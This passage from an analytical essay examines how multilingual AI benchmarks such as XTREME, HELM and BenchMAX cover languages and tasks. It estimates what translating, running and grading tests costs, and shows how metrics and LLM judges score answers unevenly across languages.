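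It would be a mistake to conclude that Ruder and colleagues should have left the new languages out. Adding useful tests can lower the density of a suite. The three broad datasets in XTREME illustrate this well, because Hu and colleagues used only part of them. The full datasets covered 176 languages for names, 122 for matching translations and 90 for parts of speech. Using all of these would have added

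(176 − 40) + (122 − 33) + (90 − 33) = 282 filled cells,

bringing the total to 442. But the grid would have needed at least 176 rows, or 1,584 cells, so its density would have been 28% at most. The suite would have had nearly three times as many tests and looked much emptier.

Conversely, anyone can raise a suite's density by deleting its least tested languages. A falling density is a problem only if the empty cells were previously filled or if people overlook them. Here the gaps existed before the suite included these languages, and adding the languages made them visible.

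### Templates as a cheaper way to fill a column

Ruder and colleagues found a way to test a single ability in 50 languages. They considered it "prohibitively expensive" to translate an existing dataset or label individual examples in that many languages, so they hired translators to translate a set of templates (sentences with blanks) and the words that fill the blanks.

One template says that one person is taller, smaller or older than another and then asks a question about the two. Filled in with names and an adjective, it might say that Ben is smaller than Frank and ask who is less small. A few templates and word lists can produce many such items. Ruder and colleagues needed to translate about 550 words into each of 49 languages, for $4,360 in total, and then generated 200 test cases per language for each of six kinds of question, or 60,000 cases in 50 languages. XQuAD, by comparison,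 requires 1,190 questions and their passages in every language.

How much work templates save depends on how easily a language's words fit into the blanks. Russian nouns change form with their role in the sentence, so translators needed extra templates and had to translate 1,043 words. Many languages require adjectives to agree with a person's gender, and for three of the six kinds of question the team used only male names to avoid writing every template twice. Some of the generated questions sound odd to native speakers. In Japanese, the question about who is less calm reads something like "Who is more not calm?"

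The items also test a narrow skill. They show whether a model understands comparisons, professions or the difference between an animal and a vehicle, but a model could get them all right and still fail to follow an ordinary news article. Ruder and colleagues treat the templates as a diagnostic tool and leave them out of the ten main tasks. Counting them as an eleventh would raise the density of XTREME-R to about 45%, slightly above that of the original XTREME, without telling users much more about most of what they do with a model. (Hu and colleagues had likewise kept their machine-translated versions of XNLI and XQuAD apart from the official tests.)

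### When is a task solved?

XTREME-R dropped two of the tasks in XTREME. PAWS-X tests whether a model can tell if two sentences with many of the same words mean the same thing, and BUCC tests whether it can find sentences that are translations of each other in two large collections. Ruder and colleagues removed them because models had improved so much that there was less room for further progress. They also noted that both tasks covered only a few languages, which were not very diverse.

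The first reason is that Hu and colleagues had required XTREME's tasks to be ones on which models fell short of human performance, so a task stops qualifying once models catch up. Progress had been especially fast in retrieval, the category that includes BUCC. The best average retrieval score on the XTREME leaderboard rose from 47.7 to 92.7 in about a year. Once every good model scores close to the maximum on a test, developers can no longer use it to tell which model is better.

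Choenni and colleagues object that it was too early to call these tasks solved, because nobody had tested most languages on them. They argue that the field should discard a task only after models have done well on it in at least all the languages they were trained on. This is a demanding condition for PAWS-X, because XLM-R, one of the leading models of the period, was trained on 100 languages and PAWS-X covers only seven: English, German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Joshi and colleagues put all seven in their best-resourced class except Korean, which is in the next one down. High scores on PAWS-X are therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles Yoruba or Burmese.

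The strength of the objection depends on what a suite is for. If it is meant to rank the best models, Ruder and colleagues were right to replace tests that no longer separated them. The change also increased coverage, since the two old tasks had 12 filled cells and the three new ones have 33. But if a suite is meant to record what models can do in each language, dropping a task because of results in seven languages removes a reason to build the missing tests. Here Choenni and colleagues seem to me to have much the better argument, especially about PAWS-X. XTREME-R still tests translation matching in 38 languages through Tatoeba, but without PAWS-X it has no test of paraphrases.

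One answer would be to retire a test separately for each language. Developers could stop running PAWS-X in German, where more results would teach them little, and keep running it in languages that have no results. Dropping a dataset from a suite makes this less likely, even though the data remains public, because researchers usually compete on the tasks in current leaderboards.

### HELM filled the other axis

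The multilingual suites focus mainly on tasks and languages. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), focuses more on models.

HELM first describes what a complete evaluation would contain, then considers which datasets it could use. Its basic unit is the scenario, which combines a task, a domain (what kind of text it is, who wrote it and when) and a language. One example is detecting abusive content in Arabic tweets from Egypt. A scenario is more specific than a task–language pair in XTREME, because two scenarios can share a task and a language but differ in domain.

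HELM drew its list of possible tasks from the subject areas of a major language-processing conference held in 2022, then kept those that ordinary users encounter, such as question answering, summarisation and detecting abuse. It could not test every combination of task and domain, so it tried to cover each dimension separately. The paper acknowledges that this can miss important interactions, for example when a model detects abuse well in general but poorly in text by members of a particular group. The multilingual suites run the same risk when they cover many languages and tasks but few combinations of the two.

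HELM's final selection had 16 core scenarios, nine of them question answering, and 26 more for specific skills and risks. For the core scenarios, HELM measured accuracy and six other qualities, including how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how much a few typing errors affect that accuracy. It covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and quality.

They then ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same scenarios, with the same way of prompting. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios. Afterwards the figure was 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models explain the rest. In cells, this means

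30 models × 16 scenarios = 480 cells,

of which about 86 had a score before and about 461 had one afterwards. The earlier figure is generous, since it includes any published result, by anyone and under any conditions. Some prominent models had no dataset in common in the papers that introduced them, and several had no public results at all.

All 480 cells concern English, the language with the most tests and the most researchers, so a shortage of datasets cannot explain why more than 80% of the cells were empty. The models and most of the tests existed, but no one had run those models on those tests. Much the same seems true today of the multilingual tests that developers could run but leave out of their reports.

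HELM took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, and used about 12.2 billion tokens of text. Running the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of GPU time. The team limited these totals by using at most 1,000 examples from each dataset. They also depended on companies for access, and could not test Google models such as PaLM because outsiders had no way to run them.

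### Why HELM stayed in English

HELM explains that it tested only in English because most of its 30 models had been built for English. It dropped translation from its list of tasks for the same reason. There were exceptions, such as BLOOM, an open model designed to be multilingual, but HELM tested BLOOM only in English too. It included some varieties of English, among them African American English and the English of several countries.

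HELM names languages other than English as a clear area for improvement and mentions Fula, a West African language with more than 65 million speakers and few if any datasets. Its framework has a place for every language, so a reader can see what is missing more easily than in a suite that only lists what it contains. But HELM's coverage figure of 96.0% is calculated over only the 16 scenarios it chose. If the denominator included those scenarios in just the 40 languages of XTREME, the same results would fill about 2.4% of the cells.

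Repeating HELM in 40 languages, at the same cost for each, would have cost about $1.5 million at 2022 prices and used about 780,000 GPU hours. That is a lot for a university but small compared with the cost of training a large model. Finding the tests would have been harder, since many of HELM's 42 scenarios had no equivalent in most of those languages. The original reason for staying in English no longer holds, because the leading models are now multilingual.

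### What HELM covers in 2026

HELM has since expanded mostly into other subjects and media, with versions for medicine and for models that process sound. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists the ten scenarios of HELM Lite, a smaller general version. Nine are in English, and the tenth is translation.

A few leaderboards cover other languages. CRFM has hosted one for Chinese and one for Thai exam questions. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) introduced one for Arabic with seven benchmarks, including school exams, a test of trustworthiness and a translated version of the knowledge test MMLU. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026) followed in May with six business tasks, such as writing articles and answering legal or financial questions.

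Both Arabic leaderboards were joint projects with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model ranked first on the original one, according to Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard*. This is a reason for some caution about the results, although CRFM publishes every prompt and response so that others can check them. The partnership also suggests how a language comes to be included. Arabic has more than 400 million speakers, but it apparently got its own version of HELM when a company with an interest in the language offered to help.

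The English and Arabic results will gradually go out of date. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project's documentation, states that HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026. systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that CRFM plans no new features or evaluations for the official leaderboards. Models released since then, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are therefore unlikely to appear on them. The software is still public, so anyone can run the tests. A Swahili dataset can be reused once it is built, but somebody has to pay to run the tests again for every new model.

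### What later suites gave up

More recent suites make different compromises, and none of them combines many languages with a broad set of demanding tasks.

Some benchmarks concentrate on one region. *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard* (Ngui, 2025) presents a suite from the research programme AI Singapore that covers Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino and Tamil. Burmese and Malay were due to follow, and the team invited contributions for Khmer and Lao. SEA-HELM includes tests of local culture and safety, which XTREME lacked. But Southeast Asia has more than a thousand languages, and the first five are all national or official languages somewhere in the region.

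AfroBench, which Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues published in 2025, is much larger, with 64 African languages, 15 tasks and 22 datasets. Like XTREME, it consists largely of existing datasets, so its coverage is uneven in the same way. Its one mathematics dataset covers fewer than 20 of the 64 languages. Still, it gives African languages a range of tests that they would be unlikely to get from a global suite, where they would have to share space with better-resourced languages.

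BenchMAX (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the densest grid of these suites. Its ten tasks include writing code, using software tools and working with very long texts, and every task is available in all 17 languages:

17 languages × 10 tasks = 170 cells, all with a test.

Huang and colleagues could fill the whole BenchMAX grid because they built it for a fixed list of languages. They machine-translated English items into the other 16 languages and had three native speakers work on each item. The amount of human work helps to explain why the list is short, though it does include Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Because most of the content originated in English, BenchMAX reveals little about local knowledge.

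ChiKhaPo (Chang and Bafna, 2025) is at the other extreme. It uses existing dictionaries and texts to test whether models understand and can produce individual words. Two of its eight subtasks each cover more than 2,700 languages, which makes at least 5,400 pairs of subtask and language, over twice as many as Uppadhyay and colleagues found in their entire audit.

If we count these word tests as translation, ChiKhaPo alone would raise the share of filled cells in the grid of 7,000 languages and 15 task categories from 1–2% to around 4%. It may be the only test for many of the languages it covers. A poor result is more informative than a good one. A model that doesn't know common words can't do much else in the language, but a model that knows the word for "fever" may still be unable to understand a parent describing one.

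## What does it cost to test one more language?

Adding a language to a 1,000-item question-answering test costs roughly $4,000 to $16,000 if people translate and check the items. Running a model on the finished test often costs less than $100. The test's builders pay once per language to produce the items and have native speakers check them, but somebody has to pay to run each new model and grade its answers.

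### Translating and checking the items

Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) give one of the more detailed public accounts of this cost in *Bridging the Gap*. They had WinoGrande translated into eight African languages, including Amharic, Bambara and Shona. WinoGrande has 3,674 short puzzles, each about 20 words long, about which of two people or things a sentence refers to. For each language, they hired one freelancer to translate, a second to check and correct the translation, and two more to rate the result.

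| Step | Eight languages | One language | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $15,126 | $1,891 | 2.6 cents |
| Checking and correction | $9,179 | $1,147 | 1.6 cents |
| Rating by two people | $4,681 | $585 | 0.8 cents |

The last two columns assume that the paper's totals cover all eight languages. The rates are low partly because the translators and checkers could use machine translation if they corrected its errors. The team paid a translation firm $11,232, or about five cents a word, for three medical sections of the exam-style test MMLU, which needed specialists. Rates can be much higher. *TransLaw* (2025), a study of legal translation in Hong Kong, cites a minimum of 12 cents a word recommended by the American Translators Association and an average of about four cents for editing.

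Skipping the check would save money, but a team that doesn't know the language can't tell in advance whether a translation needs few corrections or many. The checkers corrected 4.9% of the items in Sesotho and 65.3% in Shona.

Checking translations is also expensive when a machine produces them. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate a dozen English datasets, which produced 3.9 million items in 61 languages. The machine translation cost $57,038, or between one and two cents an item. Human checkers, paid $16 an hour, reviewed about 2,000 items in each of 15 languages for another $31,212. That is about a dollar an item, for less than 1% of the collection. At the same rate, checking every item would have cost about $4 million.

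### Writing the items from scratch

Writing questions directly in each language takes more work per question than translating them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote and reviewed the 2,278 questions in IndQA, a test about Indian culture and everyday life. The questions are in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. That is about 190 questions per language and nine per expert.

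Each question came with an English translation, an ideal answer and weighted marking criteria, and other experts reviewed it. OpenAI then kept only the questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so the experts must have written more than the 2,278 it kept.

The announcement doesn't give the cost. If each question took three hours in all, which is a guess, it would have cost $48 at the $16 an hour that Han and colleagues paid. The experts, who included a chess grandmaster and an award-winning screenwriter, may well have charged more. Translating and reviewing a 100-word item costs $16 at the professional rates above.

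Translation also spreads the cost of writing the original items across every language, whereas a natively authored test needs new items for each one. Those items differ in difficulty because they are different questions. OpenAI warns that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard" and that readers should not compare scores across languages. It plans to use the test to track how its models improve over time. A buyer who wants to know whether a model is worse in Odia than in Hindi would therefore need another test, even though OpenAI has already paid for good questions in both.

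### Why the same text costs more to run in some languages

Companies usually charge for their models by the token, so a language that needs more tokens for the same text costs more to test. Developers build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, by finding the strings of characters that occur most often in a large collection of text and giving each one its own token. English dominates most of these collections, so common English words usually become single tokens. When a script is rare in the collection, the tokenizer has to cut its words into single characters, or even into the bytes that encode each character.

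Ahia and colleagues showed in 2023 that the price of processing equivalent text varied about tenfold across languages, as *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) recounts. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap for many languages. For *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table shows how many tokens each language needs for each token in the English version.

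| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |

The Santali sentences, which are in the Ol Chiki script, became slightly more expensive with OpenAI's newer tokenizer. The Indian company Sarvam reduced the ratio to 1.8, so the high cost comes from tokenizer design and isn't inherent to the script.

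Languages written in Latin letters, such as Yoruba, can be expensive too. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) compared translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Yoruba needs 3.1 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's newer tokenizer, and Amharic 6.8 times as many. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) also found a high ratio for Yoruba, and pointed to its accent marks and to how often a language appears in the text used to build the tokenizer.

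### Grading the answers

Grading a multiple-choice test costs almost nothing, because a short program can compare the model's choices with the correct answers. This is one reason test builders like the format, although it measures little of how well a model writes.

Open-ended answers need a grader, and many teams now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The price depends heavily on the judge. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of PaperBench, in which AI systems try to reproduce research papers. Grading one attempt costs $66 with the small model o3-mini and about $830 with the larger o1. A cheaper judge isn't worth the savings if it handles the language poorly, which is a serious risk in low-resource languages.

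The alternative is to pay people to grade the answers. The checkers for MuBench spent about four minutes on each item. If grading an answer takes as long and pays the same $16 an hour, 1,000 answers cost about $1,000 to grade, and the next model's answers cost another $1,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has a test of 1,000 English items, each about 100 words long. The team pays professional translators 12 cents a word and reviewers 4 cents a word for a single pass.

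1,000 items × 100 words × ($0.12 + $0.04) = $16,000 for one language

For ten such tests in 50 languages, the bill is

50 languages × 10 tasks × $16,000 = $8 million.

At the rates that Alhanai and colleagues paid for translation and one check, these totals fall to about $4,100 and $2.1 million.

To run a model on the same items, the team pays for the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes. Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 1.36 tokens per English word, and later OpenAI models use the same tokenizer. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. If the model writes 500 tokens for each answer, one run in English costs

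(0.136 million × $5) + (0.5 million × $30) = $15.68.

The same run would cost about $25 in Hindi, $79 in Odia and $215 in Santali if the model also answered in those languages. The table below assumes the average language needs twice as many tokens as English, slightly more than the median of 1.8 times for the Indian languages that Arimbur and colleagues measured. It also assumes an LLM judge, at the same prices, reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 for each answer, before those counts are doubled.

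| Part of the cost | One language, one task | 50 languages, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $12,000 | $6 million |
| One review pass | $4,000 | $2 million |
| Running GPT-5.5 once | $31 | $16,000 |
| Grading with an LLM judge | $22 | $11,000 |
| Grading by people instead | $1,000 | $500,000 |

Running the model on all 500 tests costs about as much as building one of them. A model that reasons at length might write 5,000 tokens per answer instead of 500. That would raise the cost of running all 500 tests to about $150,000, still less than 2% of the cost of building them.

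The unequal token counts therefore can't explain why Odia and Santali have so few tests of this kind. The extra tokens make a run several times more expensive, but a run is cheap to begin with. The difference matters much more to people who use a model every day.

The example leaves out the cost of writing the English originals, recruiting people and managing the project. It also assumes that translators are available at the same price in every language, which is probably too optimistic for many languages in classes 0 and 1.

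At $16,000 a cell, filling the grid of 7,000 languages and 15 task categories would cost about $1.7 billion, much of it for cells that matter to nobody. A more realistic aim is ten tests for one neglected language, which would cost $160,000. Few university groups could easily raise that much for a single language, but a large developer could, since Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million. Cost is therefore a better explanation for the gaps left by universities, which build most multilingual benchmarks, than for those left by large companies.

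### The estimate of $11 million

Wu and colleagues estimate that the benchmarks in the 2,024 papers they examined cost more than $11 million to build between 2021 and 2024. They assumed an average of ten cents per example, which works out to about 110 million examples, or some 54,000 per paper. They give no source for the ten cents, and in their abstract they put the cost at "tens of millions of dollars" instead.

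Ten cents may be reasonable for labeling a social media post as positive or negative, and data that already has labels may cost less. But ten cents is far too little for a carefully translated question. Alhanai and colleagues paid about a dollar for each of their short items. If one in a hundred of the 110 million examples had cost $16, they alone would have cost nearly $18 million.

The estimate is therefore a rough guess, and the true cost could be several times higher. It also covers only building the tests, not running models on them.

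### Paying again for every new model

When a new model appears, all its cells are empty. Running the 23 releases in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues on the 500 tests in the example, at GPT-5.5's prices, would cost

23 models × $16,000 = $368,000,

or less than 5% of the cost of building the tests. If people graded the answers, however, grading would add about $11.5 million, more than the tests themselves cost. For open-ended questions, the choice of grader can therefore decide whether repeated testing is affordable.

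A cell can also become empty without an announcement. A company may update a model but keep its name, so the published score applies to a version customers can no longer use. Only repeated testing would show whether the update had made the model worse in, say, Amharic. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can run it on a test built later.

Many groups also pay for the same test runs. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist each testing overlapping sets of models. Most of them publish only an overall score, which other groups can't break down or reuse. Sharing the models' individual answers would save money without any new technology.

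Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI built IndQA partly because the best models already score near the maximum on MMMLU, a professionally translated version of MMLU. A team that spends $8 million on translation may have to replace some of its tests within a few years.

### Is human work now the main cost?

For short questions, running the model costs much less than translation, and it probably did before prices fell. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost for 1,000 questions therefore fell from $300 to 40 cents, but even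 $300 was less than 2% of the $16,000 for human translation and review.

Testers may not see much of this saving. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, but testers usually want to evaluate the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running leading models has been rising three- to eighteen-fold a year. If it kept rising eighteen-fold a year, the $31 run in the example would cost about $10,000 after two years, and computing could cost about as much as human work even for short questions.

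Human work already makes up a smaller share of the cost of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by browsing websites, running programs or using other tools. An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and each step adds to the tokens used. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of brain recordings, has 1,072 tasks, about as many as the example has questions. One full run costs between $15 and $2,397, depending on the model. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a cost of over $2,200 to run one model on a set of programming tasks that involve images.

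For Online Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, these costs can quickly exceed the cost of translation. If each task had 100 words of instructions, translating and reviewing them would cost $4,800 at the professional rates. Hugging Face reports that one run costs up to $1,610, so three runs of the most expensive agent would cost about as much as the translation and review.

Agents also need repeated runs, because they often complete a task once and then fail it on another run. On a customer service test called τ-bench, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs. Eight runs of the most expensive agent on Online Mind2Web would cost about $12,900. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, runs each model only once. It follows an earlier test whose runs could cost thousands of dollars per model.

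Using fewer tasks also saves less when testing agents. Hugging Face reports that testers can cut the computing for ordinary question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the reduction is at most about a factor of 3.5.

Translating only the instructions also keeps labor costs artificially low. An agent booking a bus ticket for an Odia speaker may have to read Odia websites, which someone would have to find or build for the test. The agent would then read Odia at every step, so Odia's high token count would add far more to the bill than it does for short questions.

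Speech tests probably still cost more in human work than in computing. Reading the example's 100,000 words aloud takes about 11 hours at 150 words a minute, and a fair test needs speakers with different accents, plus people to check the recordings. Processing audio usually costs more than processing text, but it would have to cost about 500 times as much to match the $16,000 for translation and review.

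## Why is a valid test harder to build in a low-resource language?

A test is valid if its scores reflect the ability its builders want to measure, and paying for more items does not guarantee this. In a low-resource language, most of the available text may come from one narrow source, and writers may spell the same word in several ways. There may also be few people experienced in labelling text or grading answers. Automatic metrics and LLM judges, the cheapest ways of marking, tend to be less reliable in these languages.

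### Texts, spelling and annotators

Test builders often start from existing text, and in many low-resource languages most of it is religious. *MENYO-20k* (2021), which presents a collection of translated Yoruba sentences, describes the Bible as the most available resource for such languages. Religious sources provided about 490,000 English-Yoruba sentence pairs. News, talks, proverbs, radio and other sources yielded only about 20,000 more.

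Treebanks show how this can distort a test. XTREME takes its part-of-speech tests from treebanks, which are collections of sentences in which people have labelled the grammatical role of every word. The Yoruba treebank contains 317 sentences from the Bible and Wikipedia, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD Yoruba YTB*. In an early release, Universal Dependencies listed the Bible as the treebank's only source. Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM* lists twelve kinds of text for a widely used English treebank, including emails, legal documents and speech, and Grew's *English GUM* gives its size as 14,353 sentences.

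If developers fine-tune a model on the English treebank and then test it on Yoruba Bible verses, the model faces a new language and a new kind of text at once, as Choenni and colleagues point out. A low score doesn't show which of the two caused the errors.

The Wolof treebank draws on 53 articles from four websites, including news, fiction and encyclopedia entries, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD Wolof WTB*. Choenni and colleagues mistakenly say that it, too, contains only Bible text, perhaps because its genre label reads "bible, wiki". Varied text therefore exists even in a language with a very small Wikipedia, but somebody has to look for it and ask permission to use it.

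Inconsistent spelling is another problem. In the Yoruba treebank, one common word appears as *àwọn*, *àwon* and *àwón*, and the word for "anyone" appears as both *ẹnikẹ́ni* and *ẹnikẹni*. Some of these may be mistakes, but many people leave out accents when they type. A test builder has to decide which forms count as correct, and a speaker of another dialect might decide differently.

Trained annotators are also scarce. The Wolof treebank lists a single contributor, the linguist Cheikh Bamba Dione, so nobody can check how often a second annotator would have chosen the same labels. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers grade chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. Most had never worked with such answers before, and some found it hard to understand what counts as a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Users of a dataset can rarely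 judge its annotators' number or experience, because only eight of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined describe who the annotators were.

### How a correct answer can score zero

After writing the test items, evaluators have to score the answers. The simplest metrics, such as exact match, compare an answer with a reference, which is usually only one of many correct forms. BLEU, a standard metric for translation, counts the words and sequences of up to four words that the answer shares with the reference.

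Both metrics are harsher on languages with rich word formation, in which a single word can express what English needs a whole sentence to say. In Swahili, "I saw her" is *nilimwona*. Many people write *nilimuona* instead, which means the same. If the reference has the first spelling and a model produces the second, the two share no words, so exact match gives zero and BLEU finds nothing to count. In English, a change to one word of "I saw her" would leave the other two intact. (Testers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test, so one such sentence lowers the score without bringing it to zero.)

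The metric chrF++ compares sequences of one to six characters as well as single words and pairs of words. *Nilimuona* shares eight of its nine single characters with the reference, six of its eight pairs, and so on, but not the whole word. A one-word answer contains no word pairs, which leaves seven shares to average:

(8/9 + 6/8 + 4/7 + 2/6 + 1/5 + 0/4 + 0/1) ÷ 7 = 0.39, or 39 out of 100.

That score is above zero but low for a correct answer. A wrong answer can score higher, as the last row of the table shows.

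| Answer | Meaning | Exact match | Words shared | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nilimwona (the reference) | I saw her | 1 | 1 of 1 | 100 |
| nilimuona | I saw her | 0 | 0 of 1 | 39 |
| nilimwonya | I warned her | 0 | 0 of 1 | 71 |

chrF++ gives credit for shared stems and endings, and Choenni and colleagues note that it matches human judgement better than BLEU in languages with rich word formation. However, it measures resemblance rather than meaning. A good translation that uses a different verb would still score badly, and somebody still has to write the reference. Nor does a score of 50 mean the same in Swahili as in French, because the two languages build their words differently.

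Exact matching can also make a model look better than it is. Watts and colleagues searched Hindi outputs for words on a list of toxic terms. The list contained mostly basic forms, so the search missed toxic outputs that used other forms.

### The same answer gets different marks in different languages

An LLM judge can accept any wording, which avoids the problem of a single reference answer. But Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that judges score the same answer differently depending on its language. They used English questions, each with a better and a worse answer, that professionals had translated into 22 other languages. Eight systems then scored the worse answer in all 23 languages.

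Four of the systems were LLM judges, which gave marks from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers train to rate answers and then use to train other models.

The judges gave an average score of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian; these averages would be equal if language made no difference. Reward models also tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81). The pattern persisted in two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Qwen's average scores on safety questions differed by 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages.

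Shifts of this size can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose native speakers would give a model 3.6 in French and 3.3 in Hindi. The four judges scored identical content 0.48 points higher in Hindi than in French, so they might give the model nearly 3.8 in Hindi and still 3.6 in French. A developer relying on those scores would then work on French, even though native speakers would rate the model lower in Hindi.

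Comparing two models within one language is safer, because the shift affects both. The judges usually still rated the better of two answers more highly. Researchers commonly check a judge only on whether it picks the better answer, so they can easily miss the shift.

The shift in scores is visible when a reward model uses the same pass mark for all languages. One model passed 23% of the worse answers to safety questions in English and 67% in Ukrainian. For example, the worse answer to "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" accepted the question's premise. It failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

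The reason the scores go up rather than down is less clear. Zhou and colleagues found higher scores in languages where the models were less certain about the text. Within a single language, however, harder texts did not consistently get higher scores, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. All the answers were the worse of a pair, and judges may overlook more of their flaws in a language they know less well.

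The study's title claims somewhat more than its data can support. All 23 languages are mid- or high-resource by its own classification, and Hindi, which got the highest marks from the judges, counts as high-resource. It is unknown whether the trend continues in Yoruba or Amharic. Subtracting a fixed amount for each language closed about 61% of the gap in acceptance rates, but calculating that amount requires the same answers in every language, which are seldom available in low-resource languages.

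### Do LLM judges agree with native speakers?

The Pariksha study by Watts and colleagues was an early large test of whether GPT-4 grades answers as native speakers do. Native speakers made about 90,000 judgements of 30 models, and GPT-4 graded the same answers. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When choosing the better of two answers, people reached 0.54 with one another and 0.49 with GPT-4. When scoring one answer at a time, they reached 0.49 with one another but only 0.31 with GPT-4, and their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.24 on questions about local culture.

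GPT-4 also missed many false statements. When human graders had marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the graders.

The problem persists with newer, better models than GPT-4. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) rescored the Pariksha answers in eight of the languages with five judges, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. The table shows the correlations between the judges' scores.

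| What they scored | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language sounds acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contains hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer does the task | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two questions, judges agree with one another about as much as people agree with one another, but they agree much less with people. The agreement between judges seems to come from shared blind spots, which averaging more judges doesn't remove, though researchers often take such agreement as a sign that the scores are right. The judges agree much more with people on whether the answer does the task, which is easier to check.

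An LLM judge can also give consistent results that are wrong. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the passages that people and LLM judges marked in AI-generated stories for five African communities. In Hausa, repeated runs of the judge marked largely the same passages, with an overlap score of 0.82 out of 1. The overlap with the passages people marked was 0.08 when the boundaries had to match exactly, and 0.20 with partial credit.

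*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.46 between judges and native speakers on grammar in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation on whether the text was correct Bashkir was 0.16, too low to distinguish from chance. The judges ranked a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, above the far newer YandexGPT-5-Lite, while native speakers ranked YandexGPT-5-Lite higher.

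Judges do much better with simple questions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used a judge to label whether models had refused a request, and native speakers of five Indian languages each reviewed 320 of the labels. The reviewers almost always agreed with the judge, except in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 labels. Seeing the judge's labels may have made the reviewers more likely to agree, but it is usually obvious whether a model has refused.

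Judges can also avoid reading the low-resource language. In *M-GATE* (2026), they see only English text that a model has translated into another language and back. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 for low-resource languages, about the same as for the other languages. This is a sensible way to check whether the meaning has survived, but it can't show whether the intermediate translation was natural, since the judges never see it.

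### Testing whether a model understands itself

*MUG-Eval* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test writing without reference texts or judges. Two copies of the same model have to solve a problem by communicating in the language being tested, and a simple program checks the result.

- In Easy Twenty Questions, one copy knows a secret word and the other has to find it among 100 candidates by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions.
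- In MCQ Conversation, one copy has a passage and the other has a multiple-choice question about it. The second copy can ask the first up to ten yes-or-no questions.
- In Code Reconstruction, one copy explains a short computer program in, say, Somali. The other has to write the program again from the explanation, and the new version must pass the original's tests.

Song and colleagues ran eight models in 30 languages, ten of them low-resource. GPT-4o rebuilt an average of 89% of the programs in high-resource languages and 75% in low-resource ones. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rebuilt 46% and 14%. The programs were the same in every language, so a model that succeeds in English and fails in Somali has probably failed because of the language. This makes the results easier to compare across languages than chrF++ scores.

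MUG-Eval still needs a language identifier to confirm that the model is using the right language, and the one that Song and colleagues chose recognises 2,102 languages. They took the secret words from Google Translate and the passages from Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties. Code Reconstruction is the only task that needs neither source, so it should be the easiest to extend to more languages.

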